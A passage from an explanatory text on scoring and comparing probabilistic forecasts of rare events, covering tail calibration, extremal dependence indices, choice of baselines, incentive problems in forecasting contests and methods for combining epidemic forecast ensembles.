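For example, they compared a skewed and a symmetric model of 1,525 daily returns on Deutsche Bank shares. The plain logarithmic score gave a Diebold–Mariano statistic of −0.39, so neither model was clearly better. The censored score gave 2.38 in favour of the skewed model when weighted towards losses beyond a threshold passed on 30% of days. When weighted towards gains, it gave −1.93, which favoured the symmetric model but fell just short of significance.

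Weighting can therefore reveal a difference that an overall score averages away. But the loss region contained more than 450 days, so this example doesn't show that weighting helps with only five or ten extreme outcomes. In Holzmann and Klar's fixed-sample simulations, the conditional likelihood score lost its power at high thresholds because too few outcomes lay beyond them.

### Why no score can settle the far tail

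As the earlier one-in-a-million mixture showed, a forecast with a badly wrong tail can have almost the same expected score as the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this for every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores. Their theorem concerns a set of possible forecasts that includes every mixture of its members. If the set contains the true distribution $G$ and a distribution $F$ with a heavier tail, it also contains forecasts whose tails differ fundamentally from $G$'s but whose expected scores are as close to $G$'s as one likes. A heavier tail here means that $F$ either allows higher values than $G$ or has exceedance probabilities whose ratio to $G$'s grows without limit farther into the tail.

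The proof uses the same kind of mixture, with a small share $\lambda$ of $F$:

$$M = (1-\lambda)G + \lambda F.$$

Let $\bar S(A,B)$ be the expected score of reporting $A$ when $B$ is true. The regret of reporting $M$ has the bound

$$\bar S(M,G)-\bar S(G,G) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big(\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\big).$$

The bound follows from properness. If outcomes came from $M$, reporting $M$ would be at least as good as reporting $G$. So $M$ must gain at least as much in the share $\lambda$ of cases that come from $F$ as it loses in the share $1-\lambda$ that come from $G$. Its advantage in the cases from $F$ can't exceed the difference in brackets, which is fixed, so the regret shrinks to zero with $\lambda$. However small $\lambda$ is, $F$ still determines how $M$ behaves far enough into the tail.

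For example, suppose the true chance of a loss above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, and a forecast gives 99.9% weight to this distribution and 0.1% to one that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/(1+x)^3$. The forecast overstates the chance of a loss above 30 by a factor of about 360,000, but its expected CRPS is only 0.0000001 worse than the true distribution's, which is 0.5. No realistic sample would be large enough to detect that difference.

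Asking forecasters directly about the tail doesn't solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring function can make the correct answer the unique best report for the largest possible value, such as the highest possible flood, or for standard measures of how heavy a tail is. Adding a one-in-a-trillion chance of a higher flood changes the correct answer but hardly changes any expected score. If the old answer had a better expected score than the new one before the change, it still does, although it is now wrong. Brehmer and Strokorb add that users often need something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which a score can assess.

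*Comparing tail forecasts* finds a related asymmetry for expected shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. If one forecaster expects smaller losses than another, a test can show that she is worse without any assumption about the tail, but showing that she is better requires one, because a huge loss that would prove her wrong may not have happened yet.

### Checking the calibration of the tail

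Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that combining several proper scores doesn't remove this limitation. They propose checking the tail directly, by testing whether a forecaster is right about how often outcomes exceed a high threshold $t$ and by how much.

The *occurrence ratio* is the number of outcomes above a threshold $t$ divided by the number the forecasts implied, which is the sum of their probabilities of exceeding $t$. It should approach 1 as $t$ rises. A ratio of 2 means that extreme outcomes happened twice as often as forecast.

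To check how far, take only the outcomes above $t$ and calculate

$$z = \frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}.$$

Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance of more than 100 admissions and a 2% chance of more than 200, and 200 people were admitted. With $t=100$, the value of $z$ is $(0.98-0.90)/0.10 = 0.8$. Over many cases, the values of $z$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean the forecasts understated how severe extreme outcomes would be.

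The severity check uses only extreme outcomes, but the occurrence ratio prevents the forecaster's dilemma from returning. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the extremist gave outcomes above 1.64 an average probability of about 80%, but only 5% of outcomes were that high, so her occurrence ratio would be 0.06.

Allen and colleagues applied these checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations in 2017 and 2018. They compared two statistical corrections to a weather model's forecasts, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on an extreme-value distribution. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tails were too light, and it failed both checks at 10 and 15 mm. The extreme-value version did much better on the checks, but it passed the severity check at 15 mm and not at 5 or 10 mm, and it narrowly failed the occurrence check at 15 mm.

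Even in this large dataset, only about 400 outcomes exceeded 15 mm, the highest threshold. The tests also assumed that all forecasts were independent, but nearby stations often get heavy rain on the same day, so the tests probably understated the uncertainty.

For independent rare events, the standard error of the occurrence ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of events, or about 5% with 400 events and 20% with 25. Twenty-five events may therefore be enough to show that a forecaster has understated a risk by half, but detecting a 10% understatement with 80% power takes about 600. Checking severity at several thresholds takes more events, and Allen and colleagues used a million simulated outcomes to illustrate their method.

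Tail calibration can't confirm anything about the tail beyond the available data. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* notes that in practice one has to assess it at finite thresholds. In the mixture example, the occurrence ratio is still 0.98 at a threshold of 10, which only 45 outcomes in a million exceed. The ratio falls to 0.56 at a threshold of 15, but only three outcomes in ten million exceed that.

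Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't reward sharpness, so it works best alongside a proper score. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses both to assess forecasts of extreme heat.

### Yes/no warnings as events get rarer

Many warning services still issue plain yes/no forecasts, like Finley's. The usual measures for these forecasts tend to zero as events become rarer, even when the warnings are far better than chance. Small samples also make the measures very uncertain, which Stephenson describes as a separate difficulty.

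The hit rate $H$ is the share of events that had a warning. Raising the threshold for an event from heavy rain to record rain usually lowers the hit rate, because the forecast must be more exact for predicted and actual rainfall to both exceed the threshold. Suppose a service issues as many warnings as there are events, and its hit rate is the square root of the base rate. The same number of random warnings would have a hit rate equal to the base rate.

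| Base rate | Hit rate | Random hit rate | Gilbert's measure | Peirce's measure | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.6% | 10% | 0.137 | 0.240 | 0.382 |
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.342 |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.335 |

At a base rate of 10%, the service catches about three times as many events as random warnings would. At 0.1%, it catches 32 times as many, but both traditional measures fall nearly to zero.

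An earlier remedy, the extreme dependency score, compares the logarithm of the base rate with the logarithm of the frequency of hits. It doesn't tend to zero, but it ignores false alarms, so a service could get a perfect score by issuing a warning every day. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, therefore proposed two new measures. The simpler one uses the hit rate and the false alarm rate $A$, the share of non-events that had a warning:

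$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln A-\ln H}{\ln A+\ln H}.$$

The first index is 0 when warnings are no more common before events than before non-events, and approaches 1 for very good warnings. Its logarithms keep it from shrinking to zero as events become rarer, because they compare how quickly the hit rate and the false alarm rate fall. In the table, it approaches one third. The second index adds terms for misses and correct all-clears, so that it treats events and non-events symmetrically. Ferro and Stephenson describe both indices as independent of the base rate and harder to manipulate than the earlier score.

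Finley's hit rate was 54.9% and his false alarm rate 2.6%, which gives an index of 0.72. Always forecasting "no tornado" has no score, because both its rates are zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The index still depends on a small number of events. Finley's hit rate is based on only 51 tornadoes, so its standard error is seven percentage points if the tornadoes are treated as independent.

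## What should a forecast be compared with?

An average error of 20 hospital admissions could be excellent during a winter surge and poor in a quiet summer. Judging it requires a comparison with either rival forecasters or a *baseline*, a simple forecast that anyone could have made. The choice of comparison can determine whether a forecast looks skilful, and some comparisons give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs.

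### Four common baselines

The status-quo forecast for a quantity is its last observed value. Forecast hubs, which collect epidemic forecasts from many teams, add a spread around this value so they can score the forecast as a distribution. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, describes the version the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) hubs use for flu and COVID-19. The median is the latest count, and the spread comes from past week-to-week changes, each counted once as a rise and once as a fall. If the past changes were +10, +30 and −20, the forecast for next week would give equal probability to rises and falls of 10, 20 and 30.

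A seasonal baseline predicts the historical average for the time of year. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* compares forecasts with the mean for the same day in earlier years. For flu, this kind of baseline would predict a winter peak but not an unusually early one.

A trend baseline assumes that recent growth will continue. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* extrapolates the growth rate between the last two counts, so 100 followed by 150 gives a forecast of 225. The researchers had planned to use only the last value as a baseline, but later added this one and a smoothed one because they wanted simple but not completely naive comparisons. For a quantity that usually grows, as many measures of AI capability do, the trend is normally harder to beat than the last value.

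The usual baseline for yes/no events is the long-run frequency, which depends on how cases are grouped. Suppose the chance of a flood is 1% in one district and 19% in another. A forecaster who knows only these two figures has an expected Brier score of 0.082, compared with 0.090 for a baseline of 10% everywhere. She appears to have skill, although she can't tell a dangerous day from a safe one in either district.

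The baseline frequency should come from earlier data. If the scorer calculates it from the outcomes of the questions being scored, the baseline includes information that no forecaster had. This can make the comparison meaningless for rare events, because none of them may happen in that set of questions, and the baseline would then be 0% and get a perfect score.

### Skill scores

A skill score is the proportion by which a forecast improves on the baseline:

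$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\bar S}{\bar S_{\text{base}}},$$

where $\bar S$ and $\bar S_{\text{base}}$ are the average penalties of the forecast and the baseline. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast that is worse than the baseline has negative skill. Some researchers report the ratio itself. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* divides each model's average WIS by that of a last-value baseline. The best ratios were about 0.8, rising to about 0.9 for the longest forecasts.

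Almost any forecast of a rare event looks excellent when compared with a weak enough baseline. If Finley's tornado forecasts are read as a 28% chance when he warned of a tornado and 0.85% when he didn't, their skill is 14% relative to forecasting the base rate of 1.8% every time. Relative to forecasting 50% every time, their skill is 94%, but forecasting 0% every time would have a skill of 93%.

With numerical forecasts, the hardest baseline to beat can change from one week to the next. Suppose a hospital had 100 admissions two weeks ago and 150 last week, and the average for this week of the year is 80. A forecaster predicts 190. The table gives her skill, measured by absolute error, if growth continues and 210 people are admitted, and if growth slows and 160 are admitted.

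| Baseline | Its forecast | Her skill if 210 come in | Her skill if 160 come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 150 | 67% | −200% |
| Seasonal average | 80 | 85% | 63% |
| Trend continued | 225 | −33% | 54% |

A forecast that repeats the last value is easy to beat while admissions are climbing and hard to beat when they level off, and the reverse is true of a forecast that extends the recent trend. A forecaster who beats only the last value during a surge may have done no more than extend the trend, so an evaluation of surges should include both comparisons.

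#### Relative scores when forecasts are missing

Teams in a forecast hub often skip some weeks or places, so their average scores may cover targets of different difficulty. Hubs deal with this by comparing models in pairs. Let $\bar S_{ij}$ be model $i$'s average score on the targets that both $i$ and $j$ forecast. With $M$ models, including the baseline, model $i$ gets the geometric mean of its ratios,

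$$\theta_i = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\bar S_{ij}}{\bar S_{ji}}\Big)^{1/M},$$

and its relative score is $\theta_i/\theta_{\text{base}}$. The baseline always gets 1, and lower is better.

For example, suppose the baseline scores 10 in a calm week and 100 in a surge week. Model A scores 8 and 80, while model B scores 9 in the calm week and doesn't forecast the surge week. B's plain average of 9 looks far better than A's 44. If we compare each pair only on the weeks both forecast, the ratio of A's score to the baseline's is 0.8, B's to the baseline's is 0.9, and B's to A's is 1.125. The relative scores are then 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, which correctly ranks A ahead, as in the week they both forecast.

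If every model forecasts every target, the other models' scores cancel out, and a model's relative score is its average score divided by the baseline's. The pairwise method therefore corrects only for missing forecasts, and does so incompletely. It accounts for surges being hard for every model, but not for the possibility that B is especially bad at them. If B would have scored 150 in the surge week, forecasting both weeks would have raised its relative score from 0.9 to about 1.45. So a team that withdraws whenever its model struggles can still look better than the baseline.

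### How much the choice of baseline matters

*Mind the Baseline* (2025) measured how much the choice of baseline matters, using ten kinds of baseline on data from the COVID-19 and influenza hubs. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which baseline was used. Saying that most models "beat the baseline" therefore means little unless the reader knows which baseline it was, and this is also true for COVID-19 models.

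*Baselines_Application_Data* (Stapper, 2025) contains the code for this research. *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl* (Stapper and Funk) describes a software package that also has ten baseline models, probably the same ten. They include the last value, the mean of recent values, the average for similar dates in past seasons, a fitted trend and more flexible statistical models. Some of these are serious forecasting methods, so part of the range from 10% to 93% may reflect differences in the baselines' sophistication as well as in their naive assumptions.

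*Mind the Baseline* also found that some baselines changed the ranking of the models considerably. Dividing every model's average by the same number leaves their order unchanged, but the order can change if the models forecast different targets, or if the scorer calculates a ratio for each place and then averages the ratios. Suppose model X has errors of 5 in a town and 90 in a city, and model Y has errors of 9 and 60. If the baseline has errors of 10 and 100, X's ratios average 0.70 and Y's 0.75, so X ranks first. If the baseline has errors of 20 and 60, X's ratios average 0.875 and Y's 0.725, so Y ranks first.

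No baseline in the study met all the criteria, and well-calibrated baselines didn't necessarily forecast well. A baseline can be calibrated but vague, like the constant 1.8% forecast for tornadoes. A last-value baseline with narrow intervals may be overconfident and still score better, because most weeks resemble the week before.

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* likewise says that the right baseline for epidemics is not obvious. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, which sets out the EPIFORGE guidelines, asks researchers to justify their choice. It also recommends that they compare new forecasts with a published model if one already does significantly better than simple models. This is sensible if the aim is to show progress. But a hospital manager who currently plans from last week's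 count needs to know whether a forecast would be more accurate than that count, so the count is the right comparison for her even if better models exist.

Since no single baseline serves both purposes, it is safest to name two or three in advance and publish the results against all of them. An evaluator who chooses the baseline afterwards can pick the winner, as can one who chooses the weight of a weighted score afterwards.

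### Why dividing by a baseline's score can spoil properness

A baseline's score depends on the outcome, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others. Suppose the baseline for a yes/no question is a probability $b$. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ and reports $p$, the expected ratio of her Brier score to the baseline's is

$$q\,\frac{(1-p)^2}{(1-b)^2} + (1-q)\,\frac{p^2}{b^2}.$$

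With a baseline of 2%, this multiplies her penalty by 1.04 if the event happens and by 2,500 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 10%, she then does best to report about 0.005%. This weighting rewards people for ruling disasters out, the opposite of the incentive to predict them in the forecaster's dilemma.

The problem is just as bad when numerical forecasts are compared with the last value week by week. Whenever the count stays the same, the baseline has no error, so the error ratio for any different forecast is infinite.

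Evaluators can reduce the distortion by dividing total scores instead of individual ones. If the forecaster faces 50 independent questions and gives each event a 10% chance, her best report is about 4%. There is only a 0.5% chance that none of the events happens, but the baseline's total penalty is then just 0.02, and dividing by such a small number has a large effect on the expected ratio. With 500 questions, her best report is 9.8%. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Epidemic hubs score thousands of forecasts, but many of them concern the same few surges, so the effective number of independent forecasts is much smaller.

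Either of two changes removes the distortion. The scorer can fix the divisor before the outcomes are known, for example by using the baseline's average score in earlier seasons, since dividing by a fixed number only changes the units. Or the scorer can subtract the baseline's score instead of dividing by it. The forecaster can't affect the amount subtracted, so the report that gives her the best expected score also gives her the best expected difference. A skill score is still a convenient way to describe results, as long as nobody's reward depends on it.

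A baseline can also adjust for the difficulty of questions. ForecastBench, which tests language models on forecasting future events, includes questions taken from prediction markets. According to *The copier line*, its tournament leaderboard measures the difficulty of these questions by how well the market price predicted the outcomes, while its baseline leaderboard estimates difficulty statistically from the submitted forecasts. The tournament uses the market price because its models can use tools, which makes it fair to compare them with the price on the day their forecasts are due. A model that copied that price would score exactly the same as the market.

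### The parimutuel gambling score

Instead of choosing a baseline, one can compare forecasters directly with each other. Seismologists adopted the parimutuel gambling score partly for this reason, and partly because it lets a forecaster sit out regions for which she has no forecast. If a forecaster splits a stake of one unit between the two outcomes according to her probability $p$, and the average probability of all the forecasters is $\bar p$, her net winnings are

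$$\frac{p}{\bar p} - 1 \ \text{ if an earthquake happens}, \qquad \frac{1-p}{1-\bar p} - 1 \ \text{ if not}.$$

Higher is better here, and the winnings of all forecasters add up to zero. If the true chance is $q$, she expects to win

$$\frac{(p-\bar p)(q-\bar p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

A forecaster's expected winnings are positive if her forecast is on the same side of the average as the true chance. For example, suppose the true chance is 0.1% and three forecasters say 0%, 0.1% and 0.5%. Their average is 0.2%, which is too high, so the two lower forecasters both have positive expected winnings. But the one who says 0% is further from the average, so her expected winnings are 0.0010, twice those of the forecaster who is exactly right. Similarly, if the average is too low, a forecaster who says a number that is too high can have higher expected winnings than one who gives the true chance.

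Serafini and colleagues show that with only two forecasters, the score is proper and its expected value is proportional to the difference between the forecasters' Brier scores. Each report then moves the average enough that exaggerating lowers a forecaster's expected score. As the number of forecasters grows, each one's influence on the average shrinks. If a forecaster had no influence, her expected score would be linear in her report $p$, and her best report would always be 0% or 100%.

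Even the two-forecaster version fails if the scorer uses it to compare several models with a common reference, as seismologists did in one Italian experiment. Serafini and colleagues calculated how two models would compare across 10,000 regions, each with a 0.1% chance of an earthquake. One model gave the true probability and the other gave a third of it. A model won only if a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero.

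| Score | Favours the true 0.1% | Favours 0.033% | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 20.8% | 0.05% | 79.1% |
| Logarithmic | 30.3% | 0.05% | 69.6% |
| Gambling, the two models against each other | 20.8% | 0.05% | 79.1% |
| Gambling, each model against a reference of 0.5% | under 0.01% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The true probability implies ten earthquakes on average. With the reference model, the gambling score favours the correct forecast only if more than 24 occur, and it favours the forecast that is three times too low if fewer than nine occur. With so few events, the proper scores usually favour neither forecast, but they hardly ever favour the wrong one.

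Serafini and colleagues found the same bias in a more realistic setting based on a five-year earthquake forecast for 8,993 areas of Italy. They treated that forecast as the truth and compared it with scaled versions of itself. When a third model in the comparison was five times too high, the gambling score ranked every scaled-down version above the truth. The Brier and logarithmic scores ranked the truth first.

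When two models cover different regions, it is safer to score them only on the regions that both cover. Serafini and colleagues suggest comparing their average Brier scores, because a model's Brier score doesn't depend on the other models in the comparison. This would be unfair where risks vary. A perfectly informed forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.001 in a region with a 0.1% risk and 0.09 in one with a 10% risk, so a model could seem more skilled just by covering only quiet regions.

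They also suggest reporting the difference between each model's score and the average forecast's score. This difference is proper only if the average leaves out the model being compared. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 0.1% and two rivals say 0.4%. If the average includes her own forecast, she gets the best expected Brier difference by reporting 0.175%, because raising her forecast also makes the average worse.

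### Prizes for finishing first

Many competitions use proper scoring rules but award a prize only to the top forecasters, which can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance and another who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she considers 80% likely.

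Contestants do behave like this. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a college basketball forecasting contest on the data-science platform Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

When a prize goes to the top-ranked forecaster, predicting an unlikely spike can improve the chance of winning even if it makes the expected score much worse. Suppose a weekly count of 100 has a 5% chance of jumping to 1,000, and 99 rivals all submit numbers close to 100. A forecaster who does the same has about a 1% chance of being closest. Forecasting 1,000 instead raises her chance to 5%, but it also raises her expected absolute error from 45 to 855. When a spike occurs, the winner may therefore be someone who forecasts one every time.

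But contests don't always reward warnings. If a rival honestly gives an event a 2% chance, a contestant who reports 0% has a 98% chance of beating that rival on the question. A top prize rewards forecasts that differ from the rivals' in a way that has a good chance of succeeding. That means forecasting a spike when nearly everyone else has forecast no change, but it may mean reporting 0% when the others have given small, honest probabilities.

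Organisers may not mind this if they only want a good combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues mention a result that, under a common model of what forecasters know, the simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts usually beat simple averages and can make use of honest reports.

#### Lotteries that reward honesty

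Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the reports and outcomes fully determine a contest's winner, honest reporting cannot always be strictly the best strategy. Forecasters can choose from infinitely many probabilities, but the contest has only finitely many possible results, so some different reports must lead to the same result. They therefore propose choosing the winner by a lottery in which forecasters with better scores have a higher chance of winning.

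One might divide each person's score by the total, but this spoils properness for the same reason as dividing by a baseline. Their mechanism, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), subtracts the rivals' scores instead. With $n$ forecasters and the Brier score, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac1n\big(1 - \text{Brier}_i + \text{average Brier score of the others}\big).$$

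These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% and says so has a 50.5% chance of winning against a rival who says 90%. If she said 95% instead, her chance would fall to 49.4%.

The drawback is that the better forecaster has only a slight advantage. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other mechanism that makes honest reporting the best strategy is better at picking the more accurate of two forecasters from a single event. For several independent events, they propose I-ELF, which holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance of choosing the best forecaster approaches 100%.

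For rare events, however, the more accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% extremely slowly. If the true risk is 2%, a forecaster who says 2% has a 50.02% chance of winning each lottery against one who says 0%. It would take about 4.4 million questions to give the more accurate forecaster an 80% chance of winning the prize. Comparing total Brier scores would take about 150 questions to give the same chance, but contestants would then have a reason to misreport. I-ELF also assumes that learning the outcome of one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which is unrealistic for surges in neighbouring cities.

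An organiser who can pay everyone avoids this trade-off. Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak proposed a rule in 2004 under which each forecaster receives her own score minus the average score of the others, where higher scores are better. The payments add up to zero, and each forecaster maximises her expected payment by reporting honestly. Some forecasters would owe money, so in practice the organiser would have to pay everyone a flat fee large enough to cover the worst possible loss.

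## Does combining forecasts remove the warning of a spike?

Combining forecasts can remove the warning of a spike, depending on how the method handles disagreement between models. If one model out of five predicts a surge, averaging the models' probabilities keeps the surge in the combined forecast as a less likely outcome, while taking the median of their predictions removes it.

Forecasters use the word "ensemble" for two things. One is many runs of a single model, as when a weather service slightly varies the starting conditions or an epidemiologist tries many plausible infection rates. If 3 of 50 such runs show a storm, 6% is a reasonable first estimate of its probability, because the runs are like random draws from a single distribution. The other kind of ensemble is a set of different models from different teams, which a forecast hub combines. Nobody drew those models at random, so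 one surge forecast among five doesn't imply a 20% chance of a surge, and whoever combines them has to decide how to interpret their disagreement.

### Three ways to combine five models

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, describe the main methods. The linear pool averages probabilities. To find the combined chance of 500 admissions or fewer, take each model's probability for that event and average the answers. Doing this for every value $x$ gives the combined distribution

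$$F_{\text{pool}}(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i(x).$$

Quantile averaging starts from a level instead of a value. Take each model's 90% quantile, for example, and average those numbers to get the combined 90% quantile. If $Q_i(\tau)$ is model $i$'s quantile at level $\tau$, the quantile mean is

$$Q_{\text{mean}}(\tau) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(\tau).$$

The quantile median uses the middle number at each level instead of the average.

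Suppose four models assign probability 1 to a count of 100 next week, and a fifth assigns probability 1 to a count of 1,000. The table shows the three combined forecasts and their CRPS for each outcome, then their average CRPS for two possible values of the true risk.

| Method | Combined forecast | CRPS if 100 | CRPS if 1,000 | Expected, 20% risk | Expected, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 100 (80%) or 1,000 (20%) | 36 | 576 | 144 | 63 |
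| Quantile median | 100 | 0 | 900 | 180 | 45 |
| Quantile mean | 280 | 180 | 720 | 288 | 207 |

If the true risk of a spike is $q$, the pool's expected score is $36 + 540q$ and the median's is $900q$. The pool does better only when $q$ is above 10%, which is half the pool's forecast probability of 20%, consistent with the twofold rule. Below 10%, keeping the lone model's warning makes the combined forecast worse than "no change".

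The quantile mean predicts 280, a count to which none of the models gave any probability. Its CRPS is 144 worse than the pool's whichever outcome occurs. Under squared error, though, 280 would be the best single forecast if the true risk were 20%.

The quantile median can remove uncertainty as easily as it can remove a warning. If three of the five models had forecast 1,000 with certainty, the combined forecast would also have been 1,000 with certainty, whatever the other two forecast.

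When all five models give the same forecast, such as a 20% chance of 1,000, all three methods return that forecast. Quantile methods discard the disagreement between models but keep the uncertainty within each model's forecast. Suppose instead that the models put the chance of the spike at 2%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. The linear pool gives it 13.8% and the quantile median gives it 5%. The quantile mean puts only 2% on 1,000, the lowest chance any model gives it, and spreads another 38% over 280, 460 and 640.

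With smoother forecasts, the two methods differ in the tails. Shandross and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. The quantile mean is a normal distribution with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The pool has the same mean but a standard deviation of 12.7, because its spread also includes the distance between the two models' means. The pool gives values above 125 an 8.2% chance, compared with 2.3% for the quantile mean.

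The right way to combine forecasts depends on why the models differ. If they are noisy estimates of one true distribution, quantile averaging is suitable because it cancels the noise. A linear pool is suitable when the models represent competing accounts of the future, one of which may be right. When only one model forecasts a surge, the cause could be noise, such as a programming error, or that model may be the only one that includes a new variant of the virus.

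### What happened in two flu seasons

Shandross and colleagues compared the methods on forecasts from FluSight, the CDC's flu forecasting challenge, for the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. They combined 42 models' forecasts of weekly hospital admissions, one to four weeks ahead, giving each model equal weight. These are averages over US states and territories:

| Forecast | WIS | Absolute error of the median | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
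|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Quantile median | 37.7 | 52.1 | 48% | 81% |
| Quantile mean | 39.5 | 54.6 | 46% | 78% |
| Last-value baseline | 47.1 | 57.2 | 50% | 78% |

The pool had the best WIS of the three, with a clear advantage in 2022–23, when flu had a large peak at an unusual time. The quantile median was well calibrated most of the time but overconfident around that peak. In calmer periods the quantile methods did better because the pool's intervals were wider than necessary. The quantile mean also had trouble after the peak. In California in early December 2022, it predicted that admissions would keep rising, with a steeper rise than the other combinations predicted.

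The pool's point forecasts were no more accurate than the median's, so its better score came from allowing for a wider range of outcomes, not from predicting the surge. I'd also be cautious about generalising from one large peak, even though it occurred in 50-odd places, because the outcomes in those places were far from independent. Shandross and colleagues expect such wide intervals to be a disadvantage in milder seasons.

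A pool of quantile forecasts also depends on an assumption about the tails. FluSight's highest quantile was 99%, so the software had to assume a shape for the distribution beyond it. Switching from normal to lognormal tails changed the pool's average WIS by only 0.001. This suggests that the choice of tail hardly affects the comparison, but a score built from quantiles up to 99% barely depends on the probability a forecast gives to rarer outcomes.

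#### Diluting an exponential forecast

Averaging can also tone down an exaggerated warning. Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, evaluated an equal-weight linear pool of three models that they had produced weekly for the Australian government. Before the August 2020 peak in the state of Victoria, one model predicted sustained exponential growth, and the top of its range was far above the eventual peak. The pool included that model's forecasts but gave them only a third of the weight. Measured by CRPS on the logarithms of case counts, the exponential model scored 37% worse than the pool before the peak, even though the pool's forecasts tended to be too low. After the peak, the same model confidently predicted a decline and scored 31% better than the pool.

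Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) examined which models help a combined forecast at each stage of an epidemic in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. They combined the UK Health Security Agency's flu models in every possible group of three, mostly by quantile averaging, and compared the combinations that included a given model with all the combinations. They scored them using the WIS per head of population and a version of the Brier score for whether admissions would rise, fall or stay level.

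Around the flu peak, the most harmful model was one that extends recent growth roughly exponentially. Models that forecast a flat line, or a return towards an average, did well there. This is as expected with the quantile mean, because one model's runaway growth raises the whole combined forecast. But a flat forecast, like the last-value baseline, benefits when growth stops, so its success at the peak is no evidence that it would help at the start of a surge. The two groups with the best balance of scores over the season each combined two models that had very wide intervals and a third whose intervals were often narrow. Kennedy and colleagues could identify those groups only after the season was over.

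#### Outliers and human judgment

Hubs often use the quantile median because one faulty model can't distort it. Shandross and colleagues note that it was the main method for short-term COVID-19 forecasts. The Australian group had only two to four models a week, so its teams reviewed each other's forecasts instead and left out those with technical faults or results that differed dramatically from what the group expected. In March 2022 they kept one very uncertain forecast for Victoria because it was consistent with the data, and the pool's intervals became extremely broad.

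Inspecting an unusual forecast can show whether it is an error or a real warning, which no averaging formula can do. However, the person inspecting it may reject a correct early warning as an error because it contradicts everyone's expectations.

### Do more models help?

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, using forecasts from the European COVID-19 hub from March 2021 to March 2022. For cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the UK and France, they built combinations of every possible size from the available models and compared each combination's WIS with that of the quantile median of all models.

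Scores improved most as combinations grew from two to four models, then levelled off or improved slowly. With few exceptions, combinations of four or more models beat the last-value baseline. Larger combinations also varied less in quality, so the choice of models mattered less. Choosing the models with the best scores over the previous four weeks did not consistently improve results. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend an unweighted median of about four to six models.

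Their results average over the whole year and don't separate surges from calm periods, so this advice may not hold for warnings. For example, suppose each model has a 20% chance of predicting a coming spike, independently of the others. The median predicts the spike only if most models do, which has a 5.8% chance with five models and a 0.4% chance with 15. The linear pool gives the spike some probability if at least one model predicts it, which has a 67% chance with five models and a 96% chance with 15. Adding models makes the median steadier partly by making it more likely to miss a spike that each model has only a small chance of predicting.

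#### When models make the same mistakes

Real models make correlated errors. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured the correlation between the errors of different models in the US COVID-19 hub, using forecasts of weekly cases from July 2020 to December 2022. The average correlation was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into four clusters, the average within a cluster was 0.91. They attribute this to teams using similar methods and the same few data sources.

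A correlation of 0.6 is enough to explain why gains level off so early. If $N$ unbiased models have errors of the same typical size, and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

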